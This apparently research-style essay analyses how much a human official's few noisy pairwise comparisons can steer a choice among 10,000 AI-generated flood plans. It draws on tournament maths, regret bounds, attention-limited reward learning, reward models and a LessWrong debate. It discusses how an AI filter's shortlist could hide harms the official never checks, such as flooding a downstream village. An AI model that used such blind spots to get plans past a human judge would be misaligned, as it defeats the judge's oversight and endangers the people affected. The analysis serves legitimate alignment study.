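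The best of the 10,000 plans has a 1.28% chance of being in the draw. If it has a 60% chance of winning each match, it has a 2.8% chance (0.6⁷) of winning all seven. Its overall chance of being selected is therefore 0.036%, compared with 0.01% for picking a plan at random.

| Chance that the best plan wins a match | Wins all seven rounds | Official finds the best of 1,000 | Official finds the best of 10,000 |
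|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 0.8% | 0.10% | 0.010% |
| 0.6 | 2.8% | 0.36% | 0.036% |
| 0.75 | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| 0.9 | 47.8% | 6.1% | 0.61% |

In a knockout of r rounds, her chance of finding the best plan is (2p)^r / n, because each extra round doubles the number of plans she can include but also requires the best plan to win one more match. When p is 0.75, each extra round multiplies her chance by 1.5. A knockout of 8 plans takes 7 comparisons and gives her a 0.034% chance of finding the best of 10,000, while one of 1,024 plans takes 1,023 comparisons and gives her a 0.58% chance.

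With 999 comparisons, she can enter all 1,000 plans in a simple knockout. She finds the best plan 0.6% of the time at an accuracy of 0.6, 5.7% at 0.75 and 35% at 0.9. The last is the only case that the earlier limits left open, and even there the knockout fails about two times in three.

The format matters too. Many people would go through the pile comparing each new plan with their current favourite. The best plan then has to beat every plan that comes after it, so it usually wins only if it turns up near the end. At 0.75, this method finds the best of 10,000 only 0.03% of the time, whether the official reads 100 plans or 1,000. *Random Knockout Tournaments* (2016) contains a conjecture that, of all knockout formats, playing one match at a time is the worst for the strongest player and a balanced bracket is the best, even when the odds of each match depend on the players' strengths.

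### How good the winner is

The knockout usually misses the best plan, but its winner tends to be much better than a random one. Ben-Naim, Redner and Vazquez, in *Scaling in Tournaments*, derived an exact rule for where the winner ranks when the better entrant wins each match with a fixed probability p. Let G be the chance that the winner so far comes from some top share of the field, such as the top 10%. One more round changes G to

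2pG + (1 − 2p)G²

A single random plan has a 0.1 chance of being in the top 10%, and applying the rule seven times to that figure gives the chance for the winner among 128 plans. At an accuracy of 0.6, half of all winners come from the top 20% of plans. At 0.75, half come from the top 4.5%, and at 0.9, from the top 1.2%. About 20% of winners are worse than the median plan at an accuracy of 0.6, compared with about 1.4% at 0.75.

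Ben-Naim and colleagues tested the model on 1,680 games from the US men's college basketball championship, where the lower-ranked team won 27.5% of the time. The rule reproduced the ranks of the teams that won their groups, but only with an upset rate of 17.5%. Part of the difference arises because the real schedule isn't random, but when they simulated the actual schedule, the best fit was still only 22%. Top teams probably beat much weaker opponents more reliably than the average upset rate implies. If the same is true of plans, assuming a single fixed accuracy somewhat understates how well the best ones do.

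### Fewer plans or fewer repeats

Comparing the same two plans again makes the result more reliable but leaves fewer comparisons for other plans. *Box Thirding* (Hwang and Park, 2026) studies this trade-off for budgets too small to sample every option properly. It divides failure into two cases. The best option may never become a serious candidate, or it may become one and then lose because of noisy ratings.

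Their method compares three options at a time. The one with the highest average rating moves up a level and gets more ratings, the lowest is eliminated, and the middle one waits to be compared with others later. A third of the options move up immediately, a third of those that wait move up after their next comparison, and so on, so about half advance in the long run. Sampling an option isn't enough to make it a candidate for the final choice. After six ratings, for example, the method has sampled a fourth option once but can still return only one of the first three.

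Hwang and Park tested Box Thirding in simulations based on 5,513 captions from a *New Yorker* cartoon contest, with a budget of 10,000 ratings. When the ratings had no noise, spreading them evenly over the captions worked best, because one rating was enough to judge a caption correctly. As they added noise, even spreading became much worse, while Box Thirding still performed well. In a smaller test with 128 captions and 896 ratings, the share of readers who found Box Thirding's pick at least somewhat funny was on average 4.9 percentage points lower than the share for the best caption.

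These are ratings rather than comparisons, but the official faces the same trade-off. Suppose her accuracy is 0.6 and her errors are independent. Instead of drawing 128 plans and deciding each match by one comparison, she could draw 16 and decide each match by the majority of seven comparisons. That takes 105 comparisons and raises her accuracy per match to 0.71. Her chance of finding the best of 10,000 plans increases slightly, from 0.036% to 0.041%. If her accuracy is 0.75, she does better to include more plans, because a single comparison is already fairly reliable.

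### What a random sample still delivers

Coverage is a much weaker obstacle if she only wants a very good plan. A random draw of 100 plans has a 63% chance of including at least one of the top 1%, whether the full set has 10,000 plans or a million. A draw of 10 has about a 10% chance, and a draw of 1,000 is nearly certain to include one.

The *selection gain* of a step is how far it raises the expected true value of the chosen plan above that of a random one, measured in standard deviations. If the plans' values follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 random plans averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.5, the best of 1,000 averages 3.24, and the best of all 10,000 averages 3.85. An official who reads 100 random plans and judges them perfectly therefore gets about 65% of the gain available from the whole set, despite finding its best plan only 1%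 of the time.

Errors reduce this considerably. The winner of the 128-plan knockout averages about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean when accuracy is 0.9, 1.7 when it is 0.75 and 0.8 when it is 0.6. At an accuracy of 0.6, the winner of the 16-plan version averages slightly more, about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, with fewer comparisons.

So step 4 of the argument holds for plans that share no useful features. With a budget of tens or hundreds of comparisons, the official almost certainly won't find the best of thousands. But she can still do some of the selection without an AI filter, because about 100 comparisons can get her between a fifth and three-fifths of the available gain, depending on her accuracy.

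Those fractions assume that the plans' quality follows a bell curve. If a handful of plans are far better than the rest, a random sample of 100 will probably miss them, and so miss most of the available gain.

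## What "near-equal" means and whether missing the best matters

The official almost certainly won't find the best flood plan, but that may not matter. If the plans are near-equal, as step 3 assumes, missing the best one makes almost no difference. This is the quickest objection to the six steps, and it works for some meanings of "near-equal" but not others.

### Missing the best and losing value

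Identification counts any plan but the best as a failure, while *regret* measures how much worse the official's plan is than the best one. Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, prefer expected regret as a measure when samples are few. The chance of missing the best option depends on the gap between it and the runner-up, so it usually tells us little until the number of samples is very large. If the top two plans differ by one flooded cellar, 100 comparisons won't separate them, and few people would mind which one the city built.

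If all 10,000 plans are within some small amount ε of the best, no choice can have a regret above ε, and picking a plan at random would serve the city about as well as having a perfect judge choose.

With two options, expected regret is the gap between them multiplied by the chance of picking the worse one. *Minimax Optimal Simple Regret in Two-Armed Best-Arm Identification* (2024) also uses this product. The table applies it to a single comparison under the Bradley-Terry model.

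| Gap | Chance of picking the worse plan | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.19 |
| 1.3 | 21% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.03 |

Errors are most common when the gap is tiny, but expected regret is highest when the gap is moderate. The gap with the highest expected regret shrinks in proportion to 1 divided by the square root of the number of samples, according to *Asymptotically Optimal Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification with Variance-Dependent Bounds* (2023). If the official made 100 independent comparisons of one pair, the gap with the highest regret would be about 0.15, and her expected regret at that gap would be only 0.03.

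Comparing options also takes time and money. Harding and Kandasamy (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification*, consider a firm that pays each time it shows an advert to a focus group and wants the most revenue after those costs. They show that if the gaps between adverts are small enough relative to the cost of a showing, the firm should guess. Suppose the time and money needed for one comparison are worth 0.01 units of plan value to the official. If two plans differ by less than about 0.2, she should toss a coin, because even the first comparison would use up more value than it saves.

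So the objection succeeds if every plan is close to the best, but not if only the leading plans are close to one another. When the values of 10,000 plans follow a bell curve, the best is on average only about a quarter of a standard deviation ahead of the second best, so choosing the second best by mistake makes little difference. But a random plan is on average 3.85 standard deviations behind the best.

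### Settling for a good plan

Even when the plans differ a lot, the official can aim for less than the best plan. If she draws N plans at random, the chance that at least one is in the top 1% is 1 − 0.99^N, whatever the size of the set. For a 95% chance, she needs 299 draws to get a plan in the top 1%, 59 for the top 5%, and 29 for the top 10%.

*Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization* (Lau and Ho, 1997) calls this goal softening, and compares insisting on the exact best with "hitting one speeding bullet with another". Ho and two colleagues introduced ordinal optimization in 1992 as a way to choose among designs by simulation. It relies on the fact that putting noisy measurements in the right order is easier than estimating each value precisely (*Ordinal Optimization*, Encyclopedia of Operations Research and Management Science, 2013).

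Even if the draw includes a good plan, the official still has to recognise it. Suppose she draws 256 plans and runs an eight-round knockout, which takes 255 comparisons. The draw has a 92% chance of including a top-1% plan. Ben-Naim and colleagues' rule for tournaments gives the chance that such a plan wins.

| Accuracy (p) | Winner is in the top 1% | Winner is in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4% | 33% |
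| 0.75 | 22% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 99.7% |

At an accuracy of 0.75, noise reduces a 92% chance to 22%. The softer goal of the top 10% survives the noise much better.

Lau and Ho deal with noise by keeping several options instead of one. They simulated sets of 1,000 options, gave each option one noisy score, and worked out how many of the top scorers to keep for a 95% chance that at least one is truly among the best 50. When good, middling and bad options are equally common, their formula gives about 18 if the noise spans the same range as the true values, and 28 if it spans five times that range. Someone picking blindly would need to keep about 59. The official can't score 1,000 plans, so she would need a faster judge to supply the scores.

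Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2019), in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms*, distinguish finding a good option from proving that it is good. If m of the n options are good enough, the number of samples needed to find one should be proportional to n/m times the number needed to tell a good option from a bad one. If 100 of 10,000 plans are good, n/m is 100. Proving that a plan is within ε of the best requires looking at every plan at least once, because any unread plan might be far better.

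They tested this in a simulation based on 9,061 captions from a *New Yorker* cartoon contest. Over a wide range of standards for "good", their method needed several orders of magnitude fewer samples than a standard algorithm to settle on a good caption. The standard algorithm took several million samples to certify a caption as within 0.32 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. The official could likewise end up with an excellent plan without being able to show that it was excellent.

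Finding a near-best option takes even fewer samples when quality declines smoothly. Zhao and colleagues studied sets in which the gap to the best grows steadily with rank, a pattern that fits the top 150 captions in another *New Yorker* contest. For a family of such sets, finding an option within ε of the best takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, however many options there are.

But a high rank doesn't guarantee a high value. Lau and Ho warn that the top 1% of designs may not have the top 1% of performance. In a set of ten billion, an option in the top 1% can still be a hundred million places from the best. If one plan is far better than all the others, n/m is 10,000 and the official must again search the whole set.

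### Close differences and hidden ones

Suppose the official compares two plans ten times and picks each five times. Ten comparisons are far too few to show that the plans are equally good. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for how many judgments are needed for a 90% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number is about 2.63 divided by the square of the better option's edge over guessing, which is its win rate minus 0.5. An option that wins 56% of the time needs 731 judgments. If the official used all 100 of her comparisons on one pair, she would have a 90% chance of detecting a difference only if the better plan won at least about 66% of the time.

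Such near-ties are common. Lee examined Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 votes, 17.6% had an edge of 0.10 or less. On a similar site for computer code, 41% of comparisons had an edge that small.

More judgments can reveal a small difference, but they help much less if people aren't looking at what makes one option better. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by adding two terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

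log odds of picking A over B = η + β × gap

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 means a 50% chance and 1 means 73%. The gap is the difference in value that the person would see after full reflection. The attention multiplier, β, measures how much that gap affects the person's judgment. The last term, η, is the influence of something unrelated to value, such as handsome drawings. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model has β = 1 and η = 0.

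If two plans are 0.2 apart and the official sees the difference fully (β = 1), she picks the better one 55% of the time. The same is true if they are 4 apart but β is only 0.05. Her votes look the same whether the difference is small or is large but hard for her to see, and the usual model treats both as small gaps.

Xing bases the multiplier on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only as long as it is worth the effort. In that theory β is 1 divided by the cost of information, so the differences that are hardest to check influence the choice least.

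The distinction also affects what "good enough" means. With a tolerance of 0.1, Ren and colleagues accept any plan that would win at least 40% of its comparisons with the best plan. If β is 0.05, a plan 5 units worse than the best wins 44% of those comparisons and passes, so a method can meet its guarantee and still return a bad plan.

### What low attention does to a ranking

Xing proves a lower limit on the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two options is better. If δ is the size of the gap and α is the highest acceptable chance of error, the number is at least

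4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

The formula assumes that η is zero. For a gap of 4 and a 5% chance of error, it gives at least 81 comparisons when β is 0.05 and 2,025 when β is 0.01. Halving attention (β) quadruples the number required, and when β is 0, no number of comparisons is enough.

Uneven attention causes a different problem. In Xing's example, options A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and people notice some differences more easily than others. Suppose β, which measures how easily they notice a difference, is 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C and 2 for B against C. People then prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%, so the majority prefers the better option in every pair.

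The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives each option a single score, so A's lead over C has to equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. In the votes, A's lead over C is 0.4 in log odds, but the other two leads add up to 2.4, so no set of scores can match both. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best fit gives C a score of 0, A about 0.98 and B about 1.11. B ranks first because its advantage over C was so easy to see.

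More votes wouldn't correct this, since the fit already assumes exact percentages. A more sophisticated model can't recover the true ranking from the votes alone either, since Xing shows that many combinations of value, attention and bias produce the same percentages. Counting majorities would have picked A, so the reversal affects the official only if someone fits scores to her comparisons, for example to predict what she would think of plans she hasn't read.

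Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that an even split may also reflect no preference at all. People often answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. In two datasets used to study human preferences about AI, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking consistency by repeating a question later, rewording it or changing the order of the options. If the official still has no preference after full reflection, either plan will do. But these checks can miss a difference between the plans, because an official who overlooks the same side effect every time will still answer consistently.

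### Evidence from votes and response times

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. If each model had one true score, model A's lead over C would equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, apart from random noise. Departures from this pattern made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with 2.5% expected from noise alone (p = 0.008).

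This is good evidence against a single score per model but weak evidence for the attention explanation. The votes come from many people asking about different things, which could produce the same pattern. The misfit is also small, at about 0.0034 bits per comparison before correcting for noise. Counting ties as half wins weakened the result to p = 0.06.

In the second dataset, 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gaps were known. The effect of a given gap on choices varied sixfold between people, with slopes from 0.45 for the least sensitive person to 2.70 for the most.

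A single choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Response time gave 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, with people taking 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, though people may also look longer at a bar they are already inclined to choose.

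Xing concludes that people who collect comparisons should record response times, because these can help separate a near-tie from a large gap that the person failed to resolve. The experiment supports this only in part, because it varied the size of the differences but didn't include any that took hours of reading to find. An official who never thinks about a side effect might decide quickly, and her response time wouldn't show that she had missed it.

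### Three sets of flood plans

Suppose the AI's 10,000 drafts are paraphrases of one plan, with the same walls in the same places at the same cost, and the clearest wording is worth 0.1 units more than the worst. Steps 1 to 4 are all true, since the official makes mistakes, has too few comparisons and can't find the best draft. The filter does most of the narrowing by cutting the 10,000 drafts to 20. But the argument is harmless in this case, because no choice by the filter or the official can lose more than 0.1 units.

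**Plans with an unchecked side effect.** Suppose the plans cost the same and protect the district equally well, but half do so by sending floodwater towards a village downstream. On reflection, the official would count that as a loss of 4 units. She checks only the budget and her own district's streets, so β for the downstream effect is 0.01. Between a plan of each kind, she picks the better one 51% of the time.

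The tie-breaking rule determines how likely the village is to be flooded. If a lottery draws the shortlist, the village has about an even chance of being flooded, and the expected loss is 2 units. If the filter favours shorter plans, and the plans that divert the water are shorter, all 20 plans on the shortlist may flood the village. In that case, the official can't prevent the flood by choosing among them. A rule against raising the water level downstream would exclude such plans before she read any.

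The argument is serious here, even though every plan looks equally good to her. But something other than the AI could break the tie. More comparisons wouldn't help much, since she would need at least 2,025 to settle one pair. Asking where the water goes would help far more. If that question raised β to 0.75, she would pick the better plan 95% of the time with a single comparison.

**One excellent plan takes hours to recognise.** In the third set, 9,999 plans are within 0.1 units of one another. The remaining plan is 20 units better, because it reopens an old canal that would carry away most of the floodwater. A reader needs six hours with the technical appendix to see that this would work. On a ten-minute reading, the plan looks like all the others.

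A random pick almost always has a regret of about 20 units, so missing the best plan is a large loss here. Aiming for the top 1% doesn't help, because 99 of the 100 plans in it are ordinary. A random draw of 299 plans has only a 3% chance of including the excellent one. Studying all 10,000 plans for six hours each would take 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work.

The plans in this set look near-equal only at first glance, so a choice between apparent ties can still have high stakes. Arnold and Wentworth's worry about rare good plans can be combined with step 3 only if this is possible. If the filter discards the canal plan, the official will probably never learn that it existed. But if the filter presents it as a likely winner, she can check it in six hours. She could check five such candidates in the 33 hours she had set aside for 100 comparisons.

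## How a few judgments can steer many options when the options share features

Plans share features, so one comparison can give the official information about thousands of plans she hasn't read. If she prefers a plan with low walls to a similar one with high walls, she will probably prefer low walls in other plans too. This is the main technical objection to step 4, because the limits that grow with the number of plans all assume that comparing two plans reveals nothing about the other 9,998.

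Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of an eye test. A doctor can find an accurate prescription among millions of possible ones by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times, because the doctor knows how the prescriptions relate to one another.

### Five features and 10,000 plans

Jamieson and Nowak treat each option as a point in a space with d dimensions. The person's ideal is another point in that space, and of any two options, the person prefers the one closer to it. For the flood plans, five dimensions might be cost, wall height, building time, lost parkland and expected damage. If the official prefers plan A to plan B, her ideal must lie on A's side of the boundary halfway between them. That rules out every ranking of the 10,000 plans that would require her ideal to be on the other side.

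Without shared features, singling out one complete ranking of 10,000 plans takes about 118,000 bits. With d features, the number of possible rankings is only about

n^(2d) / (2^d × d!)

For d = 5 and n = 10,000, there are about 2.6 × 10^36 possible rankings, so singling out one takes about 121 bits, or at least 121 error-free comparisons. The number needed grows roughly as d log n, so going from 10,000 plans to a million would add only about 66 comparisons.

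Jamieson and Nowak's method takes the options in random order and asks the person to compare a pair only if earlier answers don't already determine the result. At first it has to ask about most pairs. Later, the region that could contain the person's ideal is so small that every point in it gives the same answer for most pairs. By the time the method has ranked 1,000 plans, it can place nearly every new one without asking anything. In simulations with 100 options, it never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of comparisons. At that ratio, a full ranking of the flood plans would take fewer than 250 comparisons.

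The method requires knowing where every option lies in the feature space and choosing each question based on the earlier answers. If pairs are drawn at random instead, finding the exact ranking takes almost all of the 50 million possible comparisons. The result is also an average, and even with two features, some arrangements of the options require at least n − 1 comparisons.

### What noise changes

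If the official's errors are independent, the method can repeat each question and go with the majority. The number of comparisons then grows roughly as

d × (log n)² / (2p − 1)²

Dividing by (2p − 1)² multiplies the number by 4 at an accuracy of 0.75 and by 25 at 0.6. Jamieson and Nowak's formula requires 119 repeats of each question to guarantee a 90% chance of getting the whole ranking right at an accuracy of 0.75. That comes to more than 14,000 comparisons for the flood plans.

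But the official doesn't need the whole ranking. Suppose a plan's value is a weighted sum of five independent features, each following a bell curve. She compares 100 random pairs, and a standard statistical method (logistic regression) estimates the weights from her answers. A computer then scores all 10,000 plans with those weights and picks the top one. The table compares the approximate results with those of the 127-comparison knockout.

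| Average accuracy | Selection gain, knockout | Selection gain, feature model | Knockout finds the best | Feature model finds the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | about 3 | 0.04% | just under 10% |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | about 3.7 | 0.17% | nearly half the time |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | about 3.8 | 0.6% | about 70% |

At an accuracy of 0.75, she gets nearly all of the maximum possible gain of 3.85 standard deviations. Step 4 is false under these assumptions. She does this well even with random pairs because slightly wrong weights still put excellent plans near the top.

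Real judgments fit a few features less neatly. When a person repeats the same mistakes, no method can guarantee the exact ranking. To compensate, Jamieson and Nowak compare the two options in a pair with others that probably rank between them. They tested this on human judgments of how similar 100 audio recordings were. A two-dimensional map of the recordings, built from all the judgments, still contradicted 23% of the comparisons. Their method used about 700 comparisons per ranking and got 31% of pairs wrong. Adding a third dimension reduced the two error rates only to 21% and 29%.

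### Reward models

A *reward model* is a program, usually a neural network, that learns to predict which of two options a person would choose. It scores each option, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability. After each human choice, training adjusts the network to raise the chosen option's score relative to the other's. The model can then rank options that nobody has judged. People don't have to list the features because the network learns them during training.

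In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used a reward model to train a language model. For each request, the language model wrote 16 answers, and a judge chose between two of them. The reward model learned from that choice and scored all 16 answers. Training then made the language model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. The most efficient version also used the reward model's uncertainty to decide which two answers to show the judge.

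With fewer than 20,000 choices, this version matched a conventional method that used 200,000. A larger AI model trained on real human choices made the choices in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show how much human effort the method would save. One person couldn't make 20,000 careful choices in a reasonable time.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, needed only 15 comparisons per person. They first learned a set of features from many users, then estimated how much each new user cared about each one:

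score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

The features included formality and conciseness. The program chose each question to reduce its uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. In a separate test, it learned as much from 15 questions chosen this way as from more than 40 random ones. With 40 answers per user, using more than about six features helped little.

In a test of the method, 28 volunteers made 15 comparisons each. They then preferred personalized answers to the standard answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. In another test, with AI models as judges, answers based on five comparisons beat the standard ones 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for answers based on a description the user had written.

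Learning separate weights for each person matters because people want different things. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. A single reward model trained on both users' preferences gives the two styles nearly equal scores and satisfies neither user.

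### Preferential Bayesian optimization

Researchers who engineer physical products and molecules often use *preferential Bayesian optimization*. A person compares a few options. A statistical model then estimates the value of every point in the feature space and how uncertain each estimate is. A rule picks the next options to examine, favouring points with high or uncertain estimates. The person compares some of these, and the cycle repeats. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) explains that the method uses comparisons because the quality being improved exists only in the user's mind, so nobody can measure it directly.

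*Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes using this method to search 100,000 compounds for ones that act on a given protein. One chemist made 2,200 comparisons in about ten hours, or one every 16 seconds, looking at each molecule's structure and a few of its properties. The program tested only 6% of the compounds by simulation, but these included 16 of the 37 known drugs for one protein and 37 of the 58 for another. A random 6% would have included about two of the first protein's 37 drugs.

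A search based only on how strongly compounds bind to the first protein found at most 22% of that protein's drugs. That search used neither the chemist's choices nor the other properties, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the chemist. The team had also chosen those properties in advance, four for one protein and five for the other, and confirmed that they differed between drugs and other molecules.

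In *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs*, Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing the features. Forty people made 20 selections each to steer a program towards a target wheel shape. They got closer when the program searched five dimensions learned by a neural network than when it searched the nine original design parameters. Before anyone chose, geometric rules and a structural simulation had cut 2,450,000 possible designs to 30,502. Owaki and colleagues conclude that the choice of dimensions is a central part of the interaction.

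### Interactive evolution

Interactive evolution, in which a program breeds new designs from a person's favourites, works differently because the person's early choices determine which later designs ever exist. People manage about 20 rounds before they tire. If they pick the best of ten designs in each round, their picks carry at most 66 bits of information, compared with the 13.3 bits needed to identify one of 10,000 existing plans.

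How much this helps depends on whether the offspring inherit what the person liked. *Diffusion Crossover* (2026) applies the method to AI image generators, which turn random noise into a picture. It makes new images by blending the noise that produced two chosen images. The paper is a feasibility study, without tests on outside users.

Errors in the comparisons can also do a lot of damage. In *A Framework for Search and Application Agnostic Interactive Optimization*, Powers, Pell and Bongard connected 13 search methods to simulated people who only answered which of two candidates was better. The program ranked each new candidate by comparing it with earlier ones. With perfect answers, nearly every method did at least as well as it did with the true scores. At 95% accuracy, the results were significantly worse in 34% of the tests. Each run produced 5,000 candidates, which take around 54,000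 comparisons to rank. The framework had no model to predict the answers from features, so it needed comparisons for every candidate.

### Seven bits or 33

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether learning from judgments can find very rare good plans. They argued as jsteinhardt and habryka in the comments under Arnold's LessWrong post about plans for curing cancer. Much of the dispute appears on the LessWrong page *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*.

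Steinhardt asked why it matters whether 1% of plans are good or only one in ten billion. He argued that anyone who can tell good plans from bad can attach that test to an optimizer and search for good ones. In his view, the hard part is supplying enough information to find a good plan, which takes about 7 bits in the first case and 33 in the second. He called this "not a clear qualitative difference".

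Habryka asked how this would work if judging each plan took ten hours of thinking about its consequences. Steinhardt suggested training a neural network to imitate the person's judgments, then using it to train the planner. Habryka replied that the person would have to read 10^8 plans to find one to approve, which would take about 100,000 years. That figure is too low, because they were discussing odds of one in ten billion, and reading 10^10 plans would take about 11 million years.

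Steinhardt answered that comparing two bad plans shows which direction is better, so the person doesn't have to wait for a good one. Researchers had trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked more like a backflip. The person could also mark the objectionable part of a plan, and a sophisticated AI might predict approval from what it knows about the person. Habryka agreed that comparisons would help, but doubted that comparisons taking ten hours each could supply 33 bits in a reasonable time. He was more hopeful about detailed feedback.

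Habryka also objected that being able to recognise a solution doesn't always let you find one efficiently. His example was reversing a hash function, a scrambling procedure that is easy to run forwards but extremely hard to undo. A wrong guess that is nearly right gives no sign of being close, so comparing wrong guesses is useless. Steinhardt said he was claiming only that the approach works for most problems of the kind that come up in machine learning.

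Steinhardt has the better argument about how rare good plans are. If bad plans differ in ways that point towards good ones, the search doesn't have to find a good plan by chance, and 33 bits is only about five times as much information as 7. Habryka's figure of 100,000 years, or 11 million when corrected, applies only if all the bad plans look equally bad.

Habryka has the better argument about how much work the comparisons would take. If each comparison takes ten hours and is 75% accurate, getting 33 bits takes at least 176 comparisons, or about ten months of full-time work. Steinhardt later called 33 bits far too optimistic and gave even odds that the true number was between 1,000 and 100,000. Even 1,000 bits would take one person about 26 years. On Steinhardt's estimate, the judge couldn't supply most of the information, so it would have to come from what the AI has already learned about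 people.

A third commenter, JBlack, raised another problem, mistaken approvals. If one plan in ten billion is good and the judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million, about 10,000 harmful plans pass for every good one. Steinhardt answered that people can double-check and combine several sources of information. JBlack replied that such checks aren't independent, so they may share mistakes.

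### The human input in one image

The writer Gwern Branwen tried to count the bits a person contributes to a single AI image by estimating an upper limit for each kind of input. *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* describes how he used the image generator Midjourney to make the picture, an eye in a jar for his website's error page.

| Human input | Gwern's estimate, in bits |
|---|---|
| More than 9,000 earlier ratings of images, which adapt the generator to his taste | under 13 |
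| A style reference, chosen from perhaps 1,000 | under 9 |
| A prompt of about eight words | under 20 |
| Five to ten rounds of picking the best of four images | under 20 |
| Redrawing about a ninth of the image | under 2.1 |
| Choosing between two ways of enlarging it | 1 |
| Total | under 65 |

Picking the best of four images conveys at most 2 bits, so ten rounds convey at most 20. By this count, less than a third of his input came from choosing among the AI's images. Most of the rest came from the prompt, the style reference and the earlier ratings, which narrowed what the generator would produce before he saw any of it.

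The figure of 13 bits for the ratings is the least reliable. Gwern took the logarithm of 9,000, which gives the information needed to pick one item out of 9,000. That many ratings could carry far more information about his taste, though it is unclear how much of that information affected this image.

Gwern adds that a perfect model could create the exact image he wanted from scratch in fewer than 30 best-of-four choices. Thirty choices carry up to 60 bits, enough to single out one image among about a billion billion. In practice, he thinks around 25 bits of his work went on things like rejecting or repairing malformed images, which a better generator wouldn't have produced. Midjourney also had no access to the ideas behind the picture, and his choices could convey them only if some of the four images matched those ideas better than others.

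### Who supplies the features

Shared features can defeat step 4, but someone has to supply them and a way to extend the official's answers to plans she hasn't read. The AI usually extends the answers, and often it supplies the features too. (Whether a filter trained on her choices then acts for her is a separate question.) Dang and colleagues chose the drug properties themselves, while a neural network produced Owaki and colleagues' five dimensions. Shenfeld and colleagues used AI-simulated users to learn the features for their volunteers, and each simulated user had two preferences from a list of seven attributes. A volunteer who cared about something outside that list might have had no way to express it.

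Some methods need no features, but they still depend on what the AI generates. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding a statement that a divided group can accept when an AI can write an unlimited number of them. The number of statements and judgments the method needs grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance, and doesn't depend on how many statements are possible. But a group can block a statement only if its members all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it, and the AI's output determines those shares. Chooi and colleagues therefore warn that the people involved must find the source of the statements broadly acceptable.

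Missing features also limit what the official can gain. If the five features account for half the variation in the plans' true value, then even with perfect weights she gains at most about 2.7 standard deviations instead of 3.85. If an omitted feature is unrelated to the others, her choice does not improve it.

The problem is worse if the omitted feature is linked to one she likes. Suppose sending floodwater towards the village downstream makes a plan cheaper, and the model includes cost but not the water level downstream. The model will infer from her comparisons that she likes cheap plans, and it will rank the plans that flood the village higher. More comparisons will only increase its confidence in that inference.

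Poor predictions can show that a model is missing something. In Dang and colleagues' study, a model that treated the four drug properties separately correctly predicted only 61% of the chemist's choices. Allowing for combinations of properties raised this to 74%. But checking predictions can't reveal a factor that the official never thinks about, such as the village.

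## How to divide the selection between the AI's shortlist and the human's choice

Step 6 is the claim that most of the effective optimization lies in the AI's filter. Whether that is true depends on how we measure optimization. We could measure it by how many plans each stage of the selection removes, how much each stage improves the city's final plan, or how much worse the city would do without that stage.

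### Counting the plans removed

The simplest measure is *bits of selection*, the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which a step narrows the set. A filter that cuts 10,000 flood plans to 10 narrows the set a thousandfold, or about 10 bits. The official then picks one of the ten, which adds at most 3.3 bits. By this measure, the filter does 75% of the selection. If it passed her only two plans, it would do 92%.

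But a shortlist drawn by lottery would get the same score without improving anything. All of the improvement would then come from the official's pick, and she would still get only a quarter of the credit under this count.

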